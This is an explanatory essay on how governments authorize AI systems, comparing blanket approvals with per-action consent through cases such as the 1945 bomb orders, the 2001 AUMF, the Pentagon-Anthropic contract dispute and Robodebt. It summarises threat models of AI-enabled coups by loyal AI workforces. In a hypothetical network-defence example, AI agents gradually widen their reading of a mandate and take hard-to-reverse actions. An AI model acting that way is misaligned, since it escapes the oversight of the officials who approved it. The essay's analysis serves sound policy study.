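# Standing Authorizations and Per-Action Consent in National AGI Operations

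## Two ways to approve what a government's AI does

A government can approve what a general-purpose AI system does in two ways. It can approve once, through a broad text such as "defend national security", and treat everything the text covers as approved, or it can approve each action before the system takes it. The choice matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, because such a system could act across a whole field of government at once. No country yet runs an AGI under either arrangement. The nearest evidence comes from the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and from other powers that governments grant in advance or case by case, such as war authorizations, emergency powers, surveillance warrants and approvals for air strikes.

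The atomic bomb orders of 1945 are a useful first case, because officials applied both methods to the same weapon within six weeks.

### The bomb orders of 1945

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which pooled the American and British atomic projects. They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent".

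At the end of April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the committee overseeing the joint atomic work, warned London that Washington would soon need an answer about using the bomb against Japan. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes the discussion that followed as short and mostly about the proper form of the consent. Churchill initialled the text on 1 July and Wilson delivered it at the Pentagon on 4 July. In the extracts printed in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Wilson tells the committee that his government "concurred in the use of the T. A. weapon against Japan" (T. A. stood for Tube Alloys, the British code name). The extracts mention no city, date or number of bombs. Hymans calls this "blanket consent" and reads it as covering Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further targets the Americans chose.

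Three weeks later, on 25 July, General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, ordered General Carl Spaatz of the air force to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. Spaatz was then to deliver "additional bombs" on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff" (National Archives, *Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945*). He needed new instructions only for cities not on the list. Handy controlled publicity more tightly than the bombings. Field commanders could not issue a communiqué without "specific prior authority", and the War Department had to clear every news story.

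President Harry Truman played a small part in this. Secretary of War Henry Stimson gave the formal approval and Truman put nothing in writing, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a historical guide from The President and the Bomb to who may order nuclear use. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and drafted the order, later described the president's decision as "one of noninterference". The same order covered the second bomb, whose crew set off for Kokura, met heavy cloud and turned to Nagasaki. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, argues that the president had no warning of that attack and had not understood that a second bomb would be ready within days. Wellerstein told Stars and Stripes, the US military's newspaper, that officers had briefed Truman on the first mission up to the day before, but "nobody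 tells him about the second bomb".

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported in a memo that a third bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, sooner than planned. George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote on the memo that the bomb was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". In his notes on the memo, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, Wellerstein (2018) connects Marshall's line with Truman telling his cabinet the same day that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing.

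The order of 25 July was a standing authorization, meaning one approval that covers an open-ended number of later actions until it expires or someone withdraws it. Marshall's note replaced it with per-action consent, which requires separate approval before each action. Much of the practical difference lies in what happens when the person in charge does nothing. Under the July order, the bombing would continue unless the president intervened, which is what Groves meant by noninterference, whereas after 10 August it would stop unless he approved more.

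Joint consent, a separate matter, is approval that counts only if several independent people or bodies, called keyholders, all give it. The Quebec Agreement made Britain and the United States keyholders over one weapon. Its wording left open whether the partners had to agree once or before every use, and Britain agreed once. So in July 1945 two keyholders had given a standing authorization, and in August the president alone took over approval of each bomb. Nobody in 1945 tried having both governments approve each bomb. Marshall's note did not change the British consent, which, as Hymans reads it, would have covered a third bomb too.

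Historians disagree about how much Britain's consent to using the atomic bomb mattered. John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, who wrote the official histories, held that British leaders knew their opinion hardly counted and followed the Americans. Hymans argues that Churchill made a choice, and that he heard few objections because he kept the project secret from almost everyone who might have raised one. Three of the men he did tell had doubts about going ahead without more diplomatic groundwork. One of them, Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

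On either reading, Britain had a say only in the principle. According to *What's the Context?* (2015), by the British government's historians, the Americans made the decisions in the detailed planning and the British did not know all the details. By early 1946 the two governments had reduced the right of consent to "prior consultation", and in 1948 they renegotiated the arrangement and cancelled the Quebec Agreement.

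### Why human staff limit a broad mandate

A mandate is the text that tells an AI system and its operators what they may pursue and by what means. Governments have long written broad mandates for people, and these tend to be narrower in practice than on paper, partly because the means to carry them out are limited. The July 1945 order allowed any number of atomic bombs on four Japanese cities, but the project had only two ready in early August and could not drop a third until at least eight days after Nagasaki. That delay gave Truman time to learn what had happened and change the rule.

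Human organisations have limits of this sort built in. An agency has a limited number of staff, who work limited hours and draw salaries that a legislature has to fund. Even a president with a sweeping mandate and 500 investigators has to choose which cases to pursue. Legislatures have deliberately used their control of funding to impose such limits. Early US Congresses, for example, set "the precise numbers of troops" and even their daily rations, as the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe notes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026).

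Staff can also delay an action they have been told to take. On 13 August 1945 the deadline for shipping material for the third bomb arrived, and Groves could reach neither Stimson nor Marshall. Neither Groves nor Handy thought they had the authority to delay any longer, but Groves did so anyway. He asked Handy to tell Marshall that he was exceeding his instructions and would ship nothing until the two of them had spoken, according to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023). Marshall later said he was glad of the delay.

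O'Keefe bases a general argument on this kind of behaviour. Soldiers and civil servants hold varied values, which usually differ somewhat from the president's. They owe a duty to the law and the Constitution, and they lack many of the legal protections a president has. An official who carries out an unlawful order may face prosecution or struggle to find another job. Officials therefore have strong personal reasons to resist abuse, even if no court or committee has noticed it.

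An AI workforce need not have any of them. O'Keefe argues that, unless the law requires otherwise, a government could build systems that obey without exception. They would not fear criminal liability or have crises of conscience, and they could act in unison at superhuman speed. One AI system could also do more harm than one bad official, because it could eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy, and a flaw or misplaced loyalty in it would then affect every office at once.

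A year earlier, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had made a similar case in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report about how a small group might use AI to seize power. They point out that even dictators depend on other people to staff the army, run the ministries and do the work that pays for both, which spreads power among more people. A leader who could replace those people with personally loyal AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

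The report estimates that if AI systems reach the computing efficiency of the human brain by 2030, a single AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock, giving each about five times a person's working hours. It also projects that the systems will get through a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. For physical work, it cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. These projections rest on large assumptions about hardware, but their direction is harder to dispute, because copying software costs much less than hiring and training people.

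There is more room for doubt about reluctance. Forethought does not claim that AI systems will be blindly loyal by default, and it expects real pressure, especially in government and the military, to make them follow the law. Developers already write documents that say how their models should behave and what they should refuse, so it should be possible to build some reluctance back in. The worry is who decides how much. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army in a hurry buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. O'Keefe, who has argued for building government AI to follow the law, adds that the law always has gaps and that a clever system will be good at finding them. A system trained only to stay within the law would also carry out a lawful but plainly wrong order that a human official could refuse.

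Human restraint is not very reliable either. The bombing of Nagasaki went ahead under an open-ended order without anyone asking the president, and Halifax's suggestion of a warning had no effect. O'Keefe concedes that officials can abuse power themselves. No government has yet replaced most of its staff with AI, so both works offer arguments about incentives and costs rather than observations. Still, the modest version of the claim seems sound: when the staff are human, many of the limits on a broad mandate are not written into it, and a government that replaces those staff with AI has to restore the limits deliberately.

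### Where governments stand in late 2026

The US government uses AI models that private companies build, and one of the main disputes of 2026 has been over who decides how it may use them. The Defense Department designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply chain risk, and on 26 March federal judge Rita Lin granted the company a preliminary injunction. O'Keefe describes a wider debate over whether language models may serve in lethal autonomous weapons, what rules should govern their use on intelligence, and what a contract permits when it allows "any lawful use". Read literally, an "any lawful use" clause is about as broad as a standing authorization can be, because it approves in advance whatever the law does not forbid.

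Politicians and company leaders have been arguing about government ownership of AI companies. On 5 June Donald Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had argued for something similar, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). By early July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was proposing that the leading AI companies give five percent of their equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times story summarised by Moon in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Adam Thierer argued against government control of any kind in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), called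 for nationalization, arguing that the companies are dangerous and are embedding themselves in the security state. At the start of November the stakes were still under discussion, according to Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026).

Ownership does not settle who approves what the systems do. A five percent shareholder has no say over what a model does day to day, and a state that owned a laboratory outright would still need a rule for approving its work. No national AGI project operates under joint consent today. Proposals close to it, such as O'Keefe's plan for Congress to approve certain government deployments by statute, have not been implemented.

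### An invented example: defending government networks

Suppose a country uses an AGI to protect the state's computers. Three keyholders (the executive, the legislature and a court) all approve a mandate that reads, in full, "defend government networks against attack".

Suppose the operators run 10,000 AI agents, each a copy of the system with its own tasks. Each agent takes 200 actions a day, for a total of 2 million. Most of these are housekeeping inside the government's own networks, such as reading a log, patching a server or blocking a suspicious address. One percent, or 20,000 a day, involve systems outside the government. For example, an agent might probe a hosting company's machine that seems to be the source of an attack. One action in 10,000, or 200 a day, is hard to reverse, such as wiping an infected server that holds the only copy of some records or disabling an attacker's equipment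 abroad. These round numbers keep the arithmetic easy, and a real deployment could look quite different.

If each agent works five times as many hours as a person, the government would need about 50,000 people to do the same work at the same hourly pace. It would have to recruit them, and the legislature would have to fund their salaries every year, which would give it a regular occasion to ask what they were doing. With agents, that occasion may never arise. Truman had eight days between Nagasaki and the earliest date for a third bomb. In that time, the agents would take 16 million actions under a single approval, about 1,600 of them hard to reverse.

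## How one broad approval comes to cover later actions

A mandate can come to cover far more than its approvers intended without any change to its wording. This tends to happen gradually, and each step can look reasonable to the people who take it.

A hypothetical mandate to "defend government networks against attack" does not define an attack or say where defence stops. The operators have to interpret it day to day, since the three keyholders have voted and gone back to other work. The operators might first decide that watching an attacker's server counts as defence. A month later, hackers get in through a software supplier, and the operators conclude that they must defend the supplier's machines too. Then a new model arrives that can disable a foreign server, where the old one could only block it. None of the keyholders had considered that when they voted. The mandate also has no end point,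 because attacks on government networks never stop.

This mandate grew because its purpose was vague, the people carrying it out decided what it meant, it came to cover new targets and new capabilities, and no event would end it. Real mandates may involve only some of these five factors, or involve them in a different order. The general warrants of the eighteenth century let officers search without naming a suspect or a place, so they left most of the choices to the officers from the start.

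### The 2001 authorization for military force

On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, Congress passed the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001). Its main provision, a single sentence, allows the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the "nations, organizations, or persons he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, or against those who harboured them, to prevent further terrorism by the same parties. The law names no enemy or country and has no end date. The words "he determines" also let the president, who will use the force, decide who was responsible for the attacks.

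The law contains one real limit, the link to the attacks of 11 September. According to the Quaker lobby group FCNL (2025), members of Congress meant the law for al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks, and the Taliban, who sheltered it in Afghanistan. Later administrations loosened the link by reading the law as covering the "associated forces" of those two groups, a phrase the law does not contain. In 2012 Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel under Barack Obama, defined an associated force as an organised armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and had joined it in hostilities against the United States or its coalition partners.

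This reading makes some sense, since a president who could return fire at al-Qaeda but not at a militia fighting beside it would be in an odd position. But it changed the test for who counted as the enemy. Congress had authorized force against whoever was responsible for the attacks, a fixed group even if nobody knows all their names. Under the new test, the enemy also included whoever was now fighting alongside them, which could change every year without another vote.

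By August 2017 the list of groups the law covered had grown long. Crisis Group, a research organisation that studies conflicts, quotes a letter to Congress from John Sullivan, then deputy secretary of state. Besides al-Qaeda and the Taliban, Sullivan named affiliated groups in Afghanistan, al-Qaeda's branches in the Arabian Peninsula and Syria, its members in Libya, al-Shabaab in Somalia, and ISIS.

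Applying the 2001 AUMF to ISIS was the biggest stretch. ISIS did not exist under that name in 2001, and by 2014 it had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting its Syrian branch, so it was hard to describe as an associated force. Officials relied instead on its descent from an earlier part of al-Qaeda. *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars* (2025), from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, mentions "successor entities" as a category alongside associated forces. Carlissa Carson, a law professor and former Army intelligence officer, told The Washington Times (2025) that such phrases had let presidents from Bush to Biden stretch the law beyond its original purpose.

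FCNL counts 19 or more countries involved, while a 2021 Brown University study cited in the National Constitution Center's *Looking back* found at least 22. The actions included air and ground operations in Syria, raids in Libya and operations against the Abu Sayyaf group in the Philippines. Presidents also relied on the law to hold prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. The United States had not yet used armed drones in combat when Congress voted, but the law's "all necessary and appropriate force" also covered them.

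The law was still in force in 2026. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which covers 2025, lists "No change" for the law's scope and for the groups it applies to. US forces kept using the law against ISIS and al-Qaeda in Iraq and Syria. The report gives two sources of approval for the strikes on two ISIS locations in Nigeria on 25 December 2025. It cites the law for them, but its opening paragraphs list Nigeria among the places where the president acted on his own constitutional powers. He also relied on those powers to bomb Iran's nuclear sites and attack alleged drug boats, so even a tightly written authorization would not have stopped everything the military did in 2025.

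Congress can end old authorizations, but it does so slowly. In December 2025 it repealed its 1991 and 2002 authorizations for the Iraq wars. The Heritage Foundation's *The Day America Finally Closed the Book on the Iraq Wars* points out that the first was meant to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which happened in February 1991. It remained law for almost 35 more years. Many emergency powers also outlast their emergencies. Jayapal and Representative Thomas Massie introduced a bill to repeal the 2001 law too. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) calls that attempt a longshot.

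### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic grew out of an "any lawful use" clause. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's usage policy for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

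In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every department contract for AI services.

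Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He made a broader argument about surveillance, based on the company's belief that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Some uses might therefore be lawful only because legislators had not imagined them.

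The two sides also argued over something close to per-action consent. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operations beyond its usage policy. That policy was purely a contractual promise. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see directly how the department used the model.

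When Anthropic refused the clause, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In California, Lin followed her March injunction with a final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond the statute. Anthropic lost its claim that the president's order to stop using its products violated the separation of powers. Lin noted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

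The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the case under the other statute, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. But both suits concern the penalties for refusing the clause, so they may end without a ruling on what the clause covers.

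A broad approval can come to cover more actions if the party that receives it can change the rules that limit it. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February, published some of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Read on its own, that limit would shrink if the department dropped the policy. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limit. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues instead that the published wording cites today's policy without fixing it in place, and Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about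 AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes a similar objection. The critics seem to be right about the published wording, although the full contract may contain more.

The user's reading of the law matters just as much. OpenAI wrote that the department "considers mass domestic surveillance illegal", but if so, it is unclear why the department fought so hard against Anthropic's ban on it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* infers that the government believes such surveillance is sometimes legal. Two parties can therefore sign the same clause in good faith and disagree about what it permits. In practice, the user's view prevails until a court or the supplier intervenes, and neither can object to a use it does not know about.

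OpenAI obtained narrower terms. On 2 March it announced added language that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including through personal data bought from companies, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. It also runs the models on its own cloud with its own safeguards, so it has a better chance of noticing misuse than Anthropic had. But the added language covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, and someone will have to decide whether those words apply when an agent collects data on Americans while doing another task.

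The clause may spread to civilian government. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, drafted rules that would require AI suppliers to grant "an irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for "any lawful Government purpose". A supplier that granted this licence would give up the power to limit or end the mandate.

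### When a program's decision counts as an official's

A mandate to run an agency works a little differently, because it hands over many routine decisions. Australian law has allowed this for more than two decades. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the department's top official may arrange for computer programs to make any decision the official could make under social security law. The law then treats each decision as the official's own. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 gives the immigration minister a similar power.

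These clauses solve a legal problem. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the majority of a federal appeals court held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Under a clause like section 6A, a program can grant a pension without leaving the grant's legal status in doubt. The official has to approve only the arrangement. The programs must be under the official's control, but no one has to look at individual decisions, and the section does not limit how many the programs make.

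Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019, is a well-known example of how automating government decisions in bulk can go wrong. A program compared people's annual income in tax records with the fortnightly income they had reported when claiming benefits. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other details, the program spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The program would then treat the benefits paid during the months without work as a debt.

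Human staff had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, but by late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

Section 6A was at most part of the cause. The government's power to recover overpayments came from other parts of social security law, which required a debt to exist. In the test case that brought the scheme down in 2019, the government conceded that averaged income could not establish that the claimant, Deanna Amato, owed anything. A human official who used the same method would also have acted unlawfully, but the program let the department repeat the error at a scale its staff could not have reached.

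The royal commission that investigated the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed, so ministers approved a savings measure without a fair description of how it would work. The commission estimated that the scheme cost about A$971 million and saved only about A$406 million.

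The commission made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted both and began consulting on a framework in November 2024. Parliament also amended the Privacy Act that year, so that from 10 December 2026 organisations covered by the act must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make. That should help people learn that a program is involved, but it does not give anyone a say before the decision is made.

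### The case for broad mandates

Defenders of broad mandates can point out that nobody can list future threats. In September 2001 Congress had only a few days, and a law that named only al-Qaeda would have been out of date fairly soon. The Heritage Foundation, which supported repealing the Iraq authorizations, still describes the 2001 law as the main statutory basis for targeting al-Qaeda, ISIS and associated forces. O'Keefe wants Congress to have more control over government AI, but he too thinks legislators cannot foresee all the choices involved and should not try to write rules for each one.

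Speed is another reason. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion for the Pentagon, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of military operations. In the network example, malicious software might spread through a ministry in minutes, and an agent that had to wait for three keyholders would be of little use. This is a strong argument for approving some urgent actions in advance, such as disconnecting an infected server. The argument is much weaker for actions that can wait, such as a surveillance programme that takes months to plan and could wait a few days for approval.

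Defenders also appeal to accountability. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a fair objection to giving a company the final say over military operations, but a weaker one to involving a legislature or a court, since the constitution already gives them a say. Some people go further and argue that once an accountable leader has approved a goal, no other approval is necessary.

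Accountability after the event also depends on someone finding out what happened and being able to act on it. Officials were answerable for Robodebt throughout, but it ran for about four years, and the public learned how it was approved only through an inquiry with the power to demand documents. Courts may be slow to step in where national security is involved. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

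On balance, the defence shows that a mandate needs some room for events its drafters could not foresee, but not that the people using the mandate should decide alone how much room to allow.

### Which steps an AGI would speed up

Predicting how an AGI's mandate would grow means extrapolating from these cases, and the effect would probably vary a good deal from step to step.

People would still write the mandate for an AGI, but they might be more tempted to word its purpose vaguely. A government that buys software to process tax returns has an obvious purpose to write down, while a system that can do almost any office work has no single purpose that would naturally limit the mandate.

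The speed-up looks largest in interpretation. The 2001 law was extended to ISIS after 13 years, and each extension needed lawyers to write an opinion and senior officials to adopt it. The 10,000 agents in the network example take 20,000 actions a day on systems outside the government. If one in a thousand of these actions relies on a slightly wider reading of "defend" than any agent has used before, that makes 20 new readings a day, or 7,300 a year. If the agents treat earlier actions as precedents, the readings would also build on each other, and each one might look too minor to report.

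However, all the agents are copies of one system, so the operators could give them a single written interpretation and require approval for any change to it. They could also question the system about borderline cases before it acts, which is hard with 50,000 employees. An AGI might then keep to the approval's original meaning better than a human agency would. But someone would have to write the interpretation and check that the agents follow it.

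Agents would also find new targets faster. Finding out who belongs to an armed group takes years of intelligence work, but agents could trace the connections between computers in seconds. They might move from an attacker's server to the company that hosts it, then to that company's other customers, and then to the firms that supply those customers' software. If the network mandate were read to cover "associated systems", it could extend to thousands of machines in an afternoon.

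New capabilities might be the hardest step for keyholders to notice, because the mandate's text stays the same while the system changes. According to Lin's ruling, Claude models are not updated like ordinary software. Anthropic trains a new model, which completely replaces the old one. The Defense Department tests each new model before using it, but the testers might not be the people who approved the mandate. Anthropic signed an agreement with the department in July 2025. The following April, it announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work. A mandate that names a purpose but no particular model would cover Mythos as well as the models available when the agreement was signed.

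Capabilities can also grow when an agency combines powers it already has. O'Keefe imagines a system that brings together purchased data, public camera footage, intelligence and information people have already given the government, such as mortgage applications. The system then identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Agencies would have collected all the data lawfully, and the system might uncover thousands of unknown crimes. A malicious government could also use it against opponents while ignoring crimes by its friends. Under an "any lawful use" mandate, it is not clear that anyone would have to approve the combination.

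The lack of an ending is mostly a fault in the text. Faster agents would not worsen that fault, but they would make each day's delay matter more, and a government that had come to depend on them would find it harder to stop using them. Even after the Pentagon had called Anthropic a threat to national security, it gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products. If the keyholders in the network example allowed the same period, agents working at full pace would take another 360 million actions, about 36,000 of them hard to reverse.

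## Scope limits: what a mandate has to specify

A scope limit is a clause that restricts a mandate's purpose, means, targets, place, resources or users. Mandates often include some of these limits and omit others. Handy's order of July 1945 named four target cities but did not limit the number of bombs. In 2001 Congress tied the use of force to the attacks of 11 September but left place, methods and scale to the president. A mandate for an AI system can also restrict which version of the system is used.

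| What the mandate fixes | What this prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use of the system for unrelated work | Harmful ways of pursuing the approved purpose |
| Permitted means | Methods the keyholders never considered | Harmful combinations of permitted methods |
| Targets | Drift from an attacker to the attacker's associates | Harm to bystanders who depend on the target |
| Place | Action on other people's property or in other countries | Effects that spread beyond the place |
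| Resource ceiling | Growth in the scale of the work | A few very damaging actions below the ceiling |
| Authorized users | Use by other agencies or officials | Misuse by people on the list |
| System version | New capabilities under an old approval | New data or instructions given to the same version |

The items in a mandate differ in how much judgement they require. Whether an action serves a purpose is a matter of opinion, and day to day, whoever wants to act usually decides. A list of machines or a maximum number of actions leaves much less to argue about, and an outsider can check it against a log. But under a ceiling of 2 million actions a day, reading a log and wiping a server each count as one action, so the ceiling cannot replace a limit on means.

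Mandates for people have no real counterpart to the version limit, because a workforce changes gradually. If the limit requires a fresh vote for every new model, the government may end up defending its networks with an old model against attackers who have a newer one. A compromise would let the operators install a new version that has passed agreed tests, and require a vote only if it has new tools or abilities. The keyholders would then depend on the tests to detect those abilities.

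### General warrants and the rule of particularity

The best-known rule about scope comes from the law of searches. It grew out of disputes over general warrants, which could leave the suspect, the place and the items sought unspecified. Writs of assistance gave customs officers in Britain and its American colonies a similar power. An officer with a writ could enter any building he suspected of holding smuggled goods without first giving a judge his reasons, and the writ remained valid until six months after the king's death. When George II died in 1760, Boston merchants opposed new writs. Their lawyer, James Otis, lost the case in 1761, but the writs remained a colonial grievance up to the Revolution.

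In England the main disputes were about the press. In November 1762 the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, sent four messengers to arrest John Entick, whom he suspected of writing for a paper critical of the government, and to bring him in "together with his books and papers". Entick sued the messengers for trespass. In 1765 the chief justice, Lord Camden, ruled that no law in the country justified what the messengers had done. *Legal Constraints*, a chapter on the limits of surveillance powers, quotes the ruling.

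The warrant in *Entick v Carrington* named Entick and was general only about his papers, all of which the messengers could take, so lawyers are not quite right when they cite it, as they often do, as the case that ended general warrants. According to the headnote in Howell's State Trials, the main point decided was that a warrant to seize the papers of someone accused of seditious libel was unlawful, and the parties did not argue the question of general warrants. Other cases of the 1760s dealt with that question directly. The retired judge Stephen Sedley, writing in the London Review of Books (*Entick v. Carrington*), takes the cases together. On his reading, they established that a warrant had to specify whom to arrest and the subject and object of the search, and that ministers could not issue such warrants themselves, except perhaps for high treason, because prosecuting crime was a matter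 for the courts.

Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, a warrant requires probable cause and must "particularly" describe the place to be searched and the people or things to be seized. Lawyers call this second requirement particularity. It stops an officer who finds nothing in one house from using the same warrant to search the house next door. It also makes the judge's approval more meaningful, because the judge can ask for evidence about the named house, which isn't possible when an officer asks to search "wherever necessary".

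Particularity controls entry better than it controls what officers do once they are lawfully inside a building, when it is hard to hold them to the purpose of the search. The rule also fits bulk data collection badly, because bulk collection is meant to gather records before anyone has a particular suspect. *Legal Constraints* describes how opponents of bulk collection in Britain have relied on the cases of the 1760s. Parliament can, however, override the protection those cases established if it uses clear words.

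An AGI would also weaken the rule by removing a practical limit on the number of searches. An officer who has to write out the grounds for each search cannot search many houses. In the network example, the agents could draft 20,000 requests a day, each naming one outside machine and giving a plausible reason to probe it. Every request would be particular, but together they might cover as much as a general warrant. So a mandate for an AGI would need to cap the number of targets as well as require someone to name them.

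### Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act

Germany has applied a similar idea to military deployments since March 2005. Under the Parliamentary Participation Act, the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces abroad on an operation that involves or is likely to involve fighting. Its request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration, and the expected cost and funding. According to a note by the Bundestag's research service, these seven items are a minimum, because members can decide responsibly only if they can see all the main elements of a deployment.

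The Bundestag can accept or reject the government's request to deploy soldiers but cannot amend it. This keeps the government responsible for proposing a workable plan. But members who want a smaller area or fewer soldiers have to vote down the whole deployment or persuade the government to submit a new request.

The Act exempts planning and preparation from the consent requirement. In an emergency the government can send troops first, but it must then ask for consent without delay and end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses. A minor deployment counts as approved unless a parliamentary group or five percent of members ask for a debate within seven days. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent to any deployment later, and the Act attaches no conditions to this right.

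One current example is Aspides, an EU naval operation that protects merchant ships in the Red Sea from the Houthis, a militia in Yemen. On 15 October 2026 the Bundestag extended German participation until 31 October 2027, with a ceiling of 350 soldiers, according to the defence ministry's announcement, *Beteiligung der Marine an EUNAVFOR Aspides im Roten Meer wird fortgeführt*. The government's request for the preceding year, *Fortsetzung der Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte* (2025), lists four tasks and nine military capabilities, describes an area stretching from the Red Sea to the Persian Gulf, and estimates the extra cost at about €23.9 million.

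It also combines limits on place and means. German forces could escort ships and gather information throughout the area, but they could not take on the task of protecting ships against attack in the Persian Gulf, the Strait of Hormuz or the part of the Gulf of Oman north of Muscat. The request halved the previous ceiling of 700 soldiers, which had allowed for a naval group on an Indo-Pacific voyage in 2024. Members approved it by 436 votes to 69, with 77 abstentions, according to osna.fm's *Germany Extends Military Deployment to Protect Red Sea Shipping*.

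Even this text has gaps. Its list of tasks is open-ended because it begins with "among other things". The number of soldiers may temporarily exceed 350 during troop rotations and emergencies. The cost is a forecast, and separate rules of engagement spell out when troops may use force. An earlier mandate had a looser limit on place. In a 2016 request quoted by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), the government asked to deploy forces against ISIS "primarily" in and over the group's area of operations, so the permitted area would change if the group moved.

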